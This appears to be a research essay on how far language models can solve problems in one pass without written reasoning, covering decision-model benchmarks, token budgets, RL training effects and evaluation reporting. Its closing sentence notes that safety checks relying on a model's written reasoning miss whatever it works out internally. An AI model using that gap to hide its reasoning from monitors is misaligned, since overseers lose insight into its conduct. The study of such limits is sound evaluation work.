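OpenAI's Decisions API is an online service that gives a model's probabilities for a list of options. According to *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it uses the same underlying model as GPT-6 Luna. That makes it the closest entry in the table to Luna without written reasoning. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the service reasons internally, but it generated no output tokens in the paper's tests.

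The API trailed Luna by only four points in general knowledge, compared with 26 to 67 points in mathematics. A general weakness of the interface can't explain such an uneven gap. Most of the open decision models beat the API's 74 percent on easy problems, including some with only 4 billion parameters, so that score is not the limit of one-pass arithmetic. Those models may have been trained on more problems of this kind. StartLux's training data, for example, included the training portions of public benchmarks.

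Multiple-choice scores make the models look better at solving problems than they are. If a model can solve a fraction $q$ of the problems and picks one of four options at random on the rest, its score is

$$a = q + \frac{1-q}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{4a-1}{3}.$$

By this formula, the API solved about 65 percent of the easy problems and 7 percent of the competition problems. With only 30 competition problems, 7 percent is indistinguishable from zero. The correction makes the benefit of thinking larger, changing AutoThink's rise from 50.8 to 92.5 percent into one from 34 to 90 percent.

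The choice of wrong options, by contrast, may have lowered the one-pass models' scores. Li and colleagues took 350 of the 600 wrong options from mistakes that a small Qwen model made when answering without reasoning. A similar model is likely to favour the same numbers in one pass, and many of the decision models descend from Qwen. One of them, Cloudflare's Clef with 27 billion parameters, got 17 percent of the competition problems right, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

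### Training a model to skip the reasoning

*General Decision Models* (2026) makes the most direct attempt to put reasoning into a decision model. The researchers let a Qwen model reason, recorded the probabilities it assigned to the options at the end, and trained it to produce the same probabilities in one pass. They needed neither correct answers nor a stronger teacher model. Their larger model, with 27 billion parameters, performed about as well as Jev on their own benchmark, but less well on decisions that required specialist knowledge.

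On SO-Arena, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 62, 42, 39 and 27 percent on the four levels of mathematics. It did worse on easy and medium problems than other decision models of its size. Training on the results of reasoning therefore did not give it the arithmetic that its written reasoning might have contained. This fits the earlier experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which the same kind of training improved a model's judgments but not its answers to word problems. However, the two decision models may have been trained on quite different questions, and the method might do better if the training questions included enough mathematics.

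StartLux offers a more favourable comparison. Zhuang and colleagues tested their models on DecisionPivot, a set of 7,800 computer-generated decisions. Most questions come in pairs that differ in one detail, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a lucky guess or crude shortcut is less likely to succeed.

| Size | AutoThink, thinking off | Instant, one pass | AutoThink, thinking when unsure |
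|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 22.3% | 47.5% | 59.9% |
| 27 billion parameters | 48.0% | 75.4% | 86.9% |

AutoThink scored about 38 points higher with written reasoning than without it at both sizes. The Instant models, which specialise in one-pass answers, closed around two thirds of that gap without written reasoning. Testing a reasoning model with its thinking turned off can therefore greatly understate what a network of the same size could do in one pass. Training alone doesn't explain the Instant models' gains, because they also have a different attention design, which lets early parts of the prompt take in information from later parts.

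However, the Instant models had not learned to do in one pass what AutoThink does in writing. One-pass training had mostly strengthened a different set of skills. The larger Instant model scored 100 percent on both resolving dependencies and applying policies, where AutoThink scored 85 and 86 percent. But it scored 36 percent on putting cases in order of priority and 43 percent on checking ledgers, where AutoThink scored 84 and 88 percent.

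These gains were also mostly limited to tasks like those in the training data. In a separate experiment, Zhuang and colleagues added training data on ratings, safety, preferences and logic. Scores rose by 8.6 points on 18 tests from the same families of tasks and by 0.3 points on tests from other families. A company can evidently teach a model to skip written reasoning on a task it knows customers will bring, but that is much narrower than teaching it to skip written reasoning in general.

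### A broader set of decisions

System1-Arena, published in October 2026, contains 92,125 questions from 268 public sources. Chen and his co-authors evaluated 30 models, with reasoning turned off where possible. On the 78,362 questions that ask for a judgment about a given text or record, the best one-pass decision model scored 73.0 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be turned off, scored 81.1 percent at its lowest reasoning setting.

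Reasoning does not necessarily explain all of that eight-point difference. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 77.4 percent with reasoning off, so it beat the best decision model without a chain of thought. Claude Opus 5.5 may share some of the advantages that made this possible.

Qwen3.8-27B allows a cleaner comparison because the same weights were tested with and without reasoning. It scored 70.2 percent in one pass and 75.6 percent with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The best decision model, Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, started from Qwen3.8-27B and reached 73.0 percent after further training. Here too, training a model to answer in one pass recovered a good part of the gain from reasoning, 2.8 of 5.4 percentage points.

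DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google, was less accurate with a little reasoning than with none. Its accuracy fell from 69.7 percent without reasoning to 56.3 percent with a limit of 128 tokens, though it recovered with larger budgets. Researchers who use a very small reasoning budget as a stand-in for no reasoning may therefore overestimate how much a model depends on written steps. Reasoning also made Qwen3.8-27B overconfident. Its average confidence in the chosen answer rose from 81 to 97 percent, far more than its accuracy did.

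### What "reasoning off" permits

The hybrid Qwen3 models showed that turning reasoning off doesn't always stop a model from writing out steps. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) separates three conditions for Qwen3.8-27B: giving probabilities for the answer options after a single pass, generating text with thinking off before answering, and thinking before answering. Only the single pass rules out written steps. With a single pass, the model answered 646 of 738 questions from real tasks correctly, and the researchers classified the other 92 as needing reasoning.

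That classification is approximate, because a lucky guess counts as solvable in one pass and another model might solve some of the 92 without reasoning. The researchers had also set aside questions that couldn't distinguish between the models, so the remaining ones don't show what share of all decisions needs reasoning.

Chen and colleagues used the single-pass method for most open models. OpenAI's models instead had to write a short structured reply with a number for every option. With reasoning off, the Sol and Luna models averaged 37 to 46 tokens per request. A model could in principle use the earlier numbers to work out the later ones, but a reply this short leaves little room for calculation.

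OpenAI's non-reasoning mode can also be very brief on other tests. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Sol in that mode used 5,280 output tokens for the whole of *AA-LCR v1.1*, a test of questions about long documents. Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, used almost as many on an average AIME problem with thinking supposedly off. The tests differ too much to show that OpenAI's models write less reasoning in their replies, since a competition problem invites a long solution and a question about a document may need only a phrase. But the token counts do show which scores could involve reasoning written in the reply.

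In tasks with many decisions, a model may also choose each action in a single pass but then read a record of what it did and what happened. This record partly substitutes for a chain of thought, so success doesn't show that the model can plan the whole task in one pass.

### Successive releases

System1-Arena's results also allow comparisons between older and newer models of the same family, all without a separate block of reasoning. The long tasks in the table, in which each action affects what happens next, include online shopping, coding, robotics and games. System1-Arena does not report results for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol on these tasks.

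| Older and newer model | Accuracy on single judgments | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna | 70.0% to 71.2% | 18.9% to 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | 76.7% to 77.4% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B | 59.3% to 65.3% | 2.5% to 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | 65.0% to 70.2% | 6.6% to 26.2% |

All four families improved. Most strikingly, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at four times as many long tasks as Qwen3-32B, despite having fewer parameters. The Qwen models wrote nothing before each decision, so the improvement can't come from longer written reasoning and shows that newer models can do more without written steps.

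It doesn't follow that they depend on reasoning less. If $a_{\text{on}}$ and $a_{\text{off}}$ are a model's scores with and without thinking, the relevant quantity is the gain from thinking,

$$G = a_{\text{on}} - a_{\text{off}},$$

measured for both the older and the newer model on the same questions. A newer model with better recall or a better grasp of instructions could raise both scores equally and leave $G$ unchanged. Qwen3.8-27B still gained more than five points from thinking, even on a benchmark made up largely of quick judgments.

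The gap between the Instant and AutoThink versions of StartLux gives a rough idea of how $G$ changes with size. On school mathematics problems, the gap shrank from 26 points at 4 billion parameters to 24 at 9 billion and 14 at 27 billion. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it grew from 10 points at 4 billion to 19 at 27 billion. The largest Instant model already solved 83 percent of the school problems in one pass, so written reasoning could have added at most 17 points. On harder questions, a larger model may have more knowledge to reason with. Whether larger models seem to need written reasoning less can therefore depend on how hard the test is.

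### Tokens per solved task

Thinking can also become shorter without becoming unnecessary. If a model writes $\bar t$ tokens per attempt on average and succeeds in a fraction $a$ of attempts, it writes

$$\frac{\bar t}{a}$$

tokens per solved task. Counting tokens this way prevents a model from looking efficient merely because it gives up early.

In the DecisionPivot tests, the 9-billion-parameter AutoThink model used an average of 1,365 tokens per question, and the 27-billion-parameter model used 304. For each pair of questions solved, the smaller model used roughly 4,600 tokens and the larger one 700. Each token takes about three times as much computation in the larger model, but it still used less than half as much computation per solved pair. The larger model answered 39 percent of the questions without reasoning, and 96 percent of those answers were right. It used reasoning on the other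 61 percent, where this raised its accuracy from 57 to 93 percent.

For comparing releases, task times are sometimes easier to find than token counts. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports that Astra completed 72.6 percent of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Dividing the time per task by the completion rate shows that the time per solved task fell from about 114 minutes to 55. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't show how much reasoning Astra did, because a model can save time by clicking fewer buttons, running on faster hardware or writing less.

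Token savings can be mistaken for absorption, as a training experiment by Zhuang and colleagues shows. They rewarded AutoThink for reasoning that led to better probabilities and penalised it for writing too much. On familiar kinds of questions, the 9-billion-parameter model's average reasoning fell from 2,494 tokens to 868, while its accuracy stayed at about 80 percent. Much of the saving came from ending repetitive loops. Before the training, more than half of the model's reasoning had hit the 4,096-token limit, often because the model was repeating itself.

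In a related test on an earlier version, the length penalty alone was enough to teach the model to finish its reasoning, even when the researchers replaced the reward for good probabilities with random noise. The 9-billion-parameter model learned to stop sooner, but it sometimes stopped too soon, and its accuracy fell by 3.4 points on DecisionPivot questions that had previously taken 2,048 to 4,095 tokens.

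### Longer tasks bring the need back

Even if a model can do a single step without writing, people may use it for tasks with many more steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how quickly this can happen. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of $s$ is about

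$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets 99 percent of steps right can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9 percent, it can complete a task of about 693 steps half the time. An improvement that would barely show on a test of single steps therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible. If the better model writes a tenth as much at each step but people give it tasks ten times as long, it writes as much in total as before.

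Real models don't have a constant error rate. To measure this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

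These models wrote down the new total on every turn and could read it back, so each addition should have been as easy as the first. Later additions were harder partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, models without thinking, including larger ones, made more mistakes on later turns. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not, perhaps because they worked through each new turn without relying on the earlier answers.

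The researchers also asked for several additions in a single turn and measured the longest list a model could add with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, failed with two words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning counterpart of V3, handled 200 words, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, and GPT-5 handled more than 1,000.

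A transformer can easily do two additions in one pass, so these failures probably reflect what the models had learned rather than a limit of their design. The models that failed date from 2025, and the decision models that solve easy arithmetic problems in one pass suggest that training can fix such short cases. This doesn't extend to a list of 1,000 additions, because of the numerical precision it would demand.

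System1-Arena shows that accuracy on single steps is a poor predictor of success on long tasks. Jev, Qwen3.5-9B and Decision-2.0-Vega-27B all got 67.8 percent of individual steps right. When their earlier decisions affected later steps, their success rates were 17.4, 5.7 and 26.5 percent, respectively. The four small decision models succeeded at most 3.1 percent of the time, compared with 32.9 percent for Gemma-4-31B, the best open model.

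That contrast is more likely due to size and training than to written reasoning, because Gemma also chose each action in one pass, without thinking. A better hint that reasoning helps comes from gpt-oss-20b, which always reasons and reached 24.7 percent despite being slightly worse than Qwen3.5-9B at individual steps. It is only a hint because these two models also differ in size and training.

Luna's score on long tasks fell from 22.9 percent to 16.9 percent when it ran through the Decisions API. Reasoning was off in both cases, so the difference must come from how the two services obtain an answer or from other changes OpenAI made for the API. Part of any gap between a decision service and a reasoning model may therefore have causes other than reasoning.

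Written reasoning also has limits on long problems. *R-Horizon* lengthens the reasoning a test requires by linking problems that depend on one another. In *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim gave eight reasoning models logic problems that required up to 22 levels of deduction. All eight fell to the level of guessing as the problems got deeper.

Making a model write more does not always help. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) found that forcing models to write out the state of a problem at length as they worked did not raise the level of complexity at which they failed. Within a subject, the point at which a model first went wrong predicted its accuracy better than the model's size did. For problems long enough to cause these failures, a later model may need more reliable written reasoning before anyone can ask whether it could solve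 them without writing.

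## How to read evaluations of models that will soon be superseded

Test results for AI models go out of date quickly. METR, a research organisation that measures which software tasks AI agents can complete, published its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 4 February 2026, about two months after the model came out. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex that month and GPT-5.4 in March. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and it may skip some releases.

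Anyone who wants to know about the next model therefore has to reason from results for an older one. People commonly infer that a model lacks a skill if it fails without written reasoning, that the next model will need little computation for tasks that now take a lot, or that later models will need written reasoning for the same tasks as the current one. Each inference needs different evidence.

### "It fails without reasoning, so the skill is absent"

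A model can fail without reasoning simply because nobody trained it to answer that way, as the StartLux models showed.

A model can also fail because it starts its solution badly. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with a copy trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. On 120 AIME problems, the base model got 10.0 percent of attempts right and the trained copy got 19.3 percent. The trained copy consistently opened its solutions with the word "Alright". Making the base model begin with that word, and changing nothing else, raised its score to 13.2 percent, a rise about a third as large as the gain from training.

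*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart. On the AIME problems, fixing the second token as well as the first made no further difference, so such cues evidently work better on some tests than on others.

One failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When the original model tried each problem 64 times with some randomness in its choice of tokens, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5 percent of its attempts were correct.

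The models in these experiments could write out their working, so the results don't reveal any hidden one-pass skill. They do show that a test can easily miss an ability that a different opening or a second try would bring out. To argue that a one-pass skill is absent, evaluators would need to try several prompts, then train a copy of the model to answer some problems in one pass and test it on others. If the copy still did no better than guessing, the case for absence would be much stronger. If it succeeded after a few hundred examples, the training might have taught the skill rather than uncovered it. That distinction hardly matters for a forecast, because the developers of the next model can do the same training.

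A finding that a model cannot do a task without written reasoning can be overturned before any new model appears, as soon as someone finds a better prompt. Only the limits that come from a network's depth last longer, and few test questions are known to reach them.

### "It succeeds only with a large budget, so the next model will do it cheaply"

A result that is expensive to reach today will probably cost much less in a year. MIRI's analysis of compute thresholds estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI tests falls about 73-fold per year, which would take a $100 result to $1.37. The estimate is very uncertain, and a different way of averaging gives 27-fold. But the price per token has also been falling, so a model can become much cheaper to run while writing just as much.

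Token counts are a better guide to how much a model still has to work out. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI with unusually large inference budgets. They separated three kinds of improvement: solving tasks that older models couldn't, solving tasks more reliably, and using fewer tokens to solve them.

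Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more reliable on five, but they used fewer tokens on only four. Token use showed no clear change on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, or on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which could have hidden savings on the easier ones, but the pattern was much the same on tasks that every model could solve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks.

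AISI has also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year and a half later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, but a 59 percent gain would have brought GPT-4o to only 2.7 steps. So most of the steps Opus 4.6 completed with 10 million tokens were ones GPT-4o could not have completed even with 100 million.

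Whether a task can be done with far fewer tokens depends partly on why it takes so many. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes using more compute on the same task from using more because the task is longer. A model that writes a large program has to write at least a concise version of the code, whereas a mathematics problem with a numerical answer could in principle take a single token. In AISI's data, agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute and millions on tasks that take an hour. Elsewhere, Redwood Research estimates that when frontier models have a 50 percent chance of completing a task, they do it for roughly 3 percent of what a person would cost. That share has not risen as the tasks have become longer, which suggests that rising costs mostly reflect longer tasks.

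The inference is safest when the answer is short and the budget went into repeated attempts. On all five benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones, newer models gained less from the extra attempts. The pattern is rough because it comes from only six models, but it is what you would expect if newer models succeed more often on the first attempt. They could still write as much in each attempt.

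To support a forecast about tokens, evaluators would have to run at least two generations of models on the same tasks with the same budgets and compare tokens per solved task. Even then, the trend could break with the next release. A forecast about cost goes out of date sooner, because companies can change prices at any time.

### "It needs written reasoning, so its successors will too"

Complexity theory gives good reason to believe this only for serial tasks of unlimited length, such as tracking the five cups. For shorter tasks, more layers or suitable training can remove the need for written steps, as when small networks learned to multiply without them.

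The only direct evidence is a one-pass test of the successor. The following example is invented. An older model scores 20 percent on a set of problems in one pass and 80 percent with reasoning. Its successor scores 45 percent in one pass. Let $o_1$ and $r_1$ be the older model's scores without and with reasoning, and $o_2$ the successor's one-pass score. The share of the older model's gain from reasoning that is now available directly is

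$$S = \frac{o_2-o_1}{r_1-o_1} = \frac{45-20}{80-20} = \frac{25}{60} \approx 42\%.$$

The evaluators then change the numbers, names and order of statements in each problem and test both models again.

| Problems | Older model, one pass | Older model, with reasoning | Successor, one pass | Share now direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 80% | 45% | 42% |
| Altered | 20% | 80% | 25% | 8% |

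The older model scores the same on the altered problems, so they are no harder for it. The successor loses 20 of the 25 points it had gained. It may have seen the original problems in its training data, or learned a method that works only when problems have a familiar form. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the successor had absorbed almost half of what used to require written reasoning.

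Even the 42 percent figure is uncertain. Suppose the older model solved 20 of 100 original problems in one pass, solved 60 only by reasoning, and never solved the other 20. If its successor still solves the first 20 in one pass, along with 25 others, those 25 could include all 20 that the older model never solved, leaving only five from the 60 that used to need reasoning. Evaluators can settle this by comparing the models problem by problem instead of subtracting one average from another.

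Sample size matters too. With 100 problems per score, and treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the successor's five-point gain on the altered problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times0.80+0.25\times0.75}{100}} \approx 5.9 \text{ points},$$

so the gain could easily be chance. With 1,000 problems, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the gain becomes hard to dismiss.

A high share also does not mean that the successor no longer needs reasoning. If the successor scored 95 percent on the original problems with reasoning and 45 percent without it, writing out its steps would still add 50 points.

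### Does reasoning bring abilities forward or create them?

These forecasts reflect a disagreement about where reasoning models' abilities come from. One view is that test-time compute gives models early access to abilities that larger models would have anyway. If so, a result that takes a lot of compute today shows what later models will do routinely. The other view is that reinforcement learning on written reasoning creates abilities that more pretraining would not, so larger models may not have them without that training.

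The case for "brought forward" rests on exchange rates. Epoch AI's central estimate was that reasoning was worth about ten times as much pretraining. If developers quadrupled their training compute every year, they would reach a tenfold increase in

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 4} \approx 1.7 \text{ years}.$$

On that assumption, thinking lets people reach a level of performance about 20 months early. In MIRI's data, models needed about 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, while models with ten times as much training compute needed about 111,000. This difference is reported as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts imply about 14-fold. Jones's trade-off in Hex has the same general form.

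But the trade-off weakens on hard tasks. MIRI's analysis also compares two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. On a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. Snell and colleagues likewise found that extra thinking helped little on problems a model almost never solved. If thinking helps large models more than small ones on hard tasks, a small model that thinks for longer can't fully preview what a large model will do.

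The opposing view concerns training rather than thinking time, so someone could accept both. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small sub-tasks it can already do, and that this produces long chains of reasoning the original model lacked. For example, suppose a solution takes ten decisions, and a base model makes each one correctly 10 percent of the time. It will get all ten right once in ten billion attempts, so in practice nobody would ever see the solution, even though the model can do every step. If training raises each decision to 90 percent, the model succeeds in 35 percent of attempts.

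Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested the idea with models whose entire training they controlled. They trained small transformers on invented word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used reinforcement learning to train them on problems of various lengths. To see whether an ability was new, they gave the models 128 attempts at each problem and counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct.

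On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made the models more reliable at the first attempt but didn't increase the share they could solve in 128 attempts. It did increase that share on longer problems, as long as the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the original models could solve occasionally. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the original models had almost always failed. Training on problems that were far too hard brought no such gains. The models also couldn't transfer their skill to a new kind of story, such as one about schools instead of zoos, unless simple examples of it made up about 1 percent or more of the pretraining data.

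Much of the evidence on the other side comes from attempts to reproduce the gains without training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues had their base model write a solution, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions affected about 4 percent of positions, or some 250 tokens per solution, and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. The base model could do nearly all of the reasoning once the trained model had supplied these few tokens. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same positions recovered much less, as did inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules.

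*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the argument that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities because it only selects among tokens the base model could already have produced. Base models often catch up with their trained counterparts when both get many attempts. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Success in many attempts is therefore a lenient test of whether a base model has an ability, unless someone also checks the steps, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue did.

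Looking inside the networks hasn't settled whether training builds new skills or activates dormant ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were barely active early in reinforcement learning and clearly active by the end. It presents this as direct evidence that training built something new. But the effect of the word "Alright" suggests that a behaviour can lie dormant until something triggers it, and the same could be true of these features.

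The controlled experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can create new abilities at the edge of what a model can already do. They don't rule out that more pretraining could have done the same. Zhang, Neubig and Yue left longer problems out of their models' pretraining. When they added a stage of ordinary next-token training on problems at the edge of the models' ability before reinforcement learning, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone for the same amount of computation. A decisive test would give a larger base model the same problems and compare it with a smaller one trained by reinforcement learning.

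On either view, these are abilities to reason *in writing*. In the AIME experiment, reinforcement learning doubled the average length of a solution, from about 3,250 tokens to 6,500. A successor might eventually absorb the skill and no longer need the written reasoning, but the gain in this experiment came with more of it.

### What an evaluation should report

If evaluators want their results to remain useful after the next release, they should publish

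1. scores at several budgets, including one large enough to show whether performance is still rising;
2. a one-pass score, with no tokens before the answer;
3. scores on fresh problems and on altered versions of the old ones;
4. the tokens the model actually used, along with the limit;
5. the date, the exact model version and the changes that should prompt a retest.

Evaluators have made the most progress on budgets. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests, run with the security company Irregular, that allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might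 reach 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. AISI asks evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a tight budget.

The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to improve. AISI estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. For the best recent models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. AISI still uses the 2.5 million limit for some comparisons because, as it explained in May 2026, models succeed too often without it for the institute to calculate an estimate. A low fixed budget is useful for comparing models on the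 same terms, but it gives a poor estimate of what a well-funded user could achieve.

METR gives each agent six runs per task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and checks afterwards whether the token budget was sufficient. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, sets a limit on cost and reads off the success rate at every smaller amount. It didn't tell the agents about the limit. An agent that knew it had little to spend might plan differently, so scores read from part of a long run may not match those from a short one. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference, Brown called for curves of performance against computation, and for companies to update their safety frameworks to reflect realistic heavy use.

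AI companies have published some of this information too. McFadyen and colleagues cite 2026 publications by Meta and Anthropic as part of the evidence that extra computation improves results on difficult tests. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported the time taken per task, which only roughly indicates how many tokens the model used.

A budget curve can also overstate a model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and generally counted a task as solved if any submission was right. When models received no feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. Extra computation doesn't always help, either. Between the usual budget and the largest one, scores rose by about 12 points on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 0.3 points on a set of difficult medical questions. The FrontierMath figure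 comes from only 12 problems.

Models can use far fewer tokens, or much less time, than they are allowed. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, GPT-5.6 Terra's average score was essentially unchanged at high reasoning effort. But the model used only 12 percent more tokens at that setting, so this was hardly a test of much longer reasoning. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by joelbkr, describes a test that gives agents ten hours to train a model, although several stopped after two to four hours on average.

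All six models in the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues ran with high reasoning effort and could use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, so even the lowest-budget points on the paper's budget curves include reasoning. These curves can show that a successor needs fewer tokens, but not that it could do the tasks without reasoning, so they can't replace one-pass scores. Decision models provide one-pass scores, but mostly on short judgments rather than the long tasks in these evaluations.

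One-pass tests are also the easiest to repeat, because each question needs only a single run of the network. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Evaluators could repeat a one-pass test, on both original and altered problems, whenever a company changes a model's weights, adds layers or introduces a new way of reasoning internally. Tests with larger token budgets need repeating when either the model or the surrounding software changes, because better tools or memory can change how much an agent achieves with the same number of tokens. Safety checks that rely on a model's written reasoning need repeating at the same points, because they cover only what the model still works out in writing.
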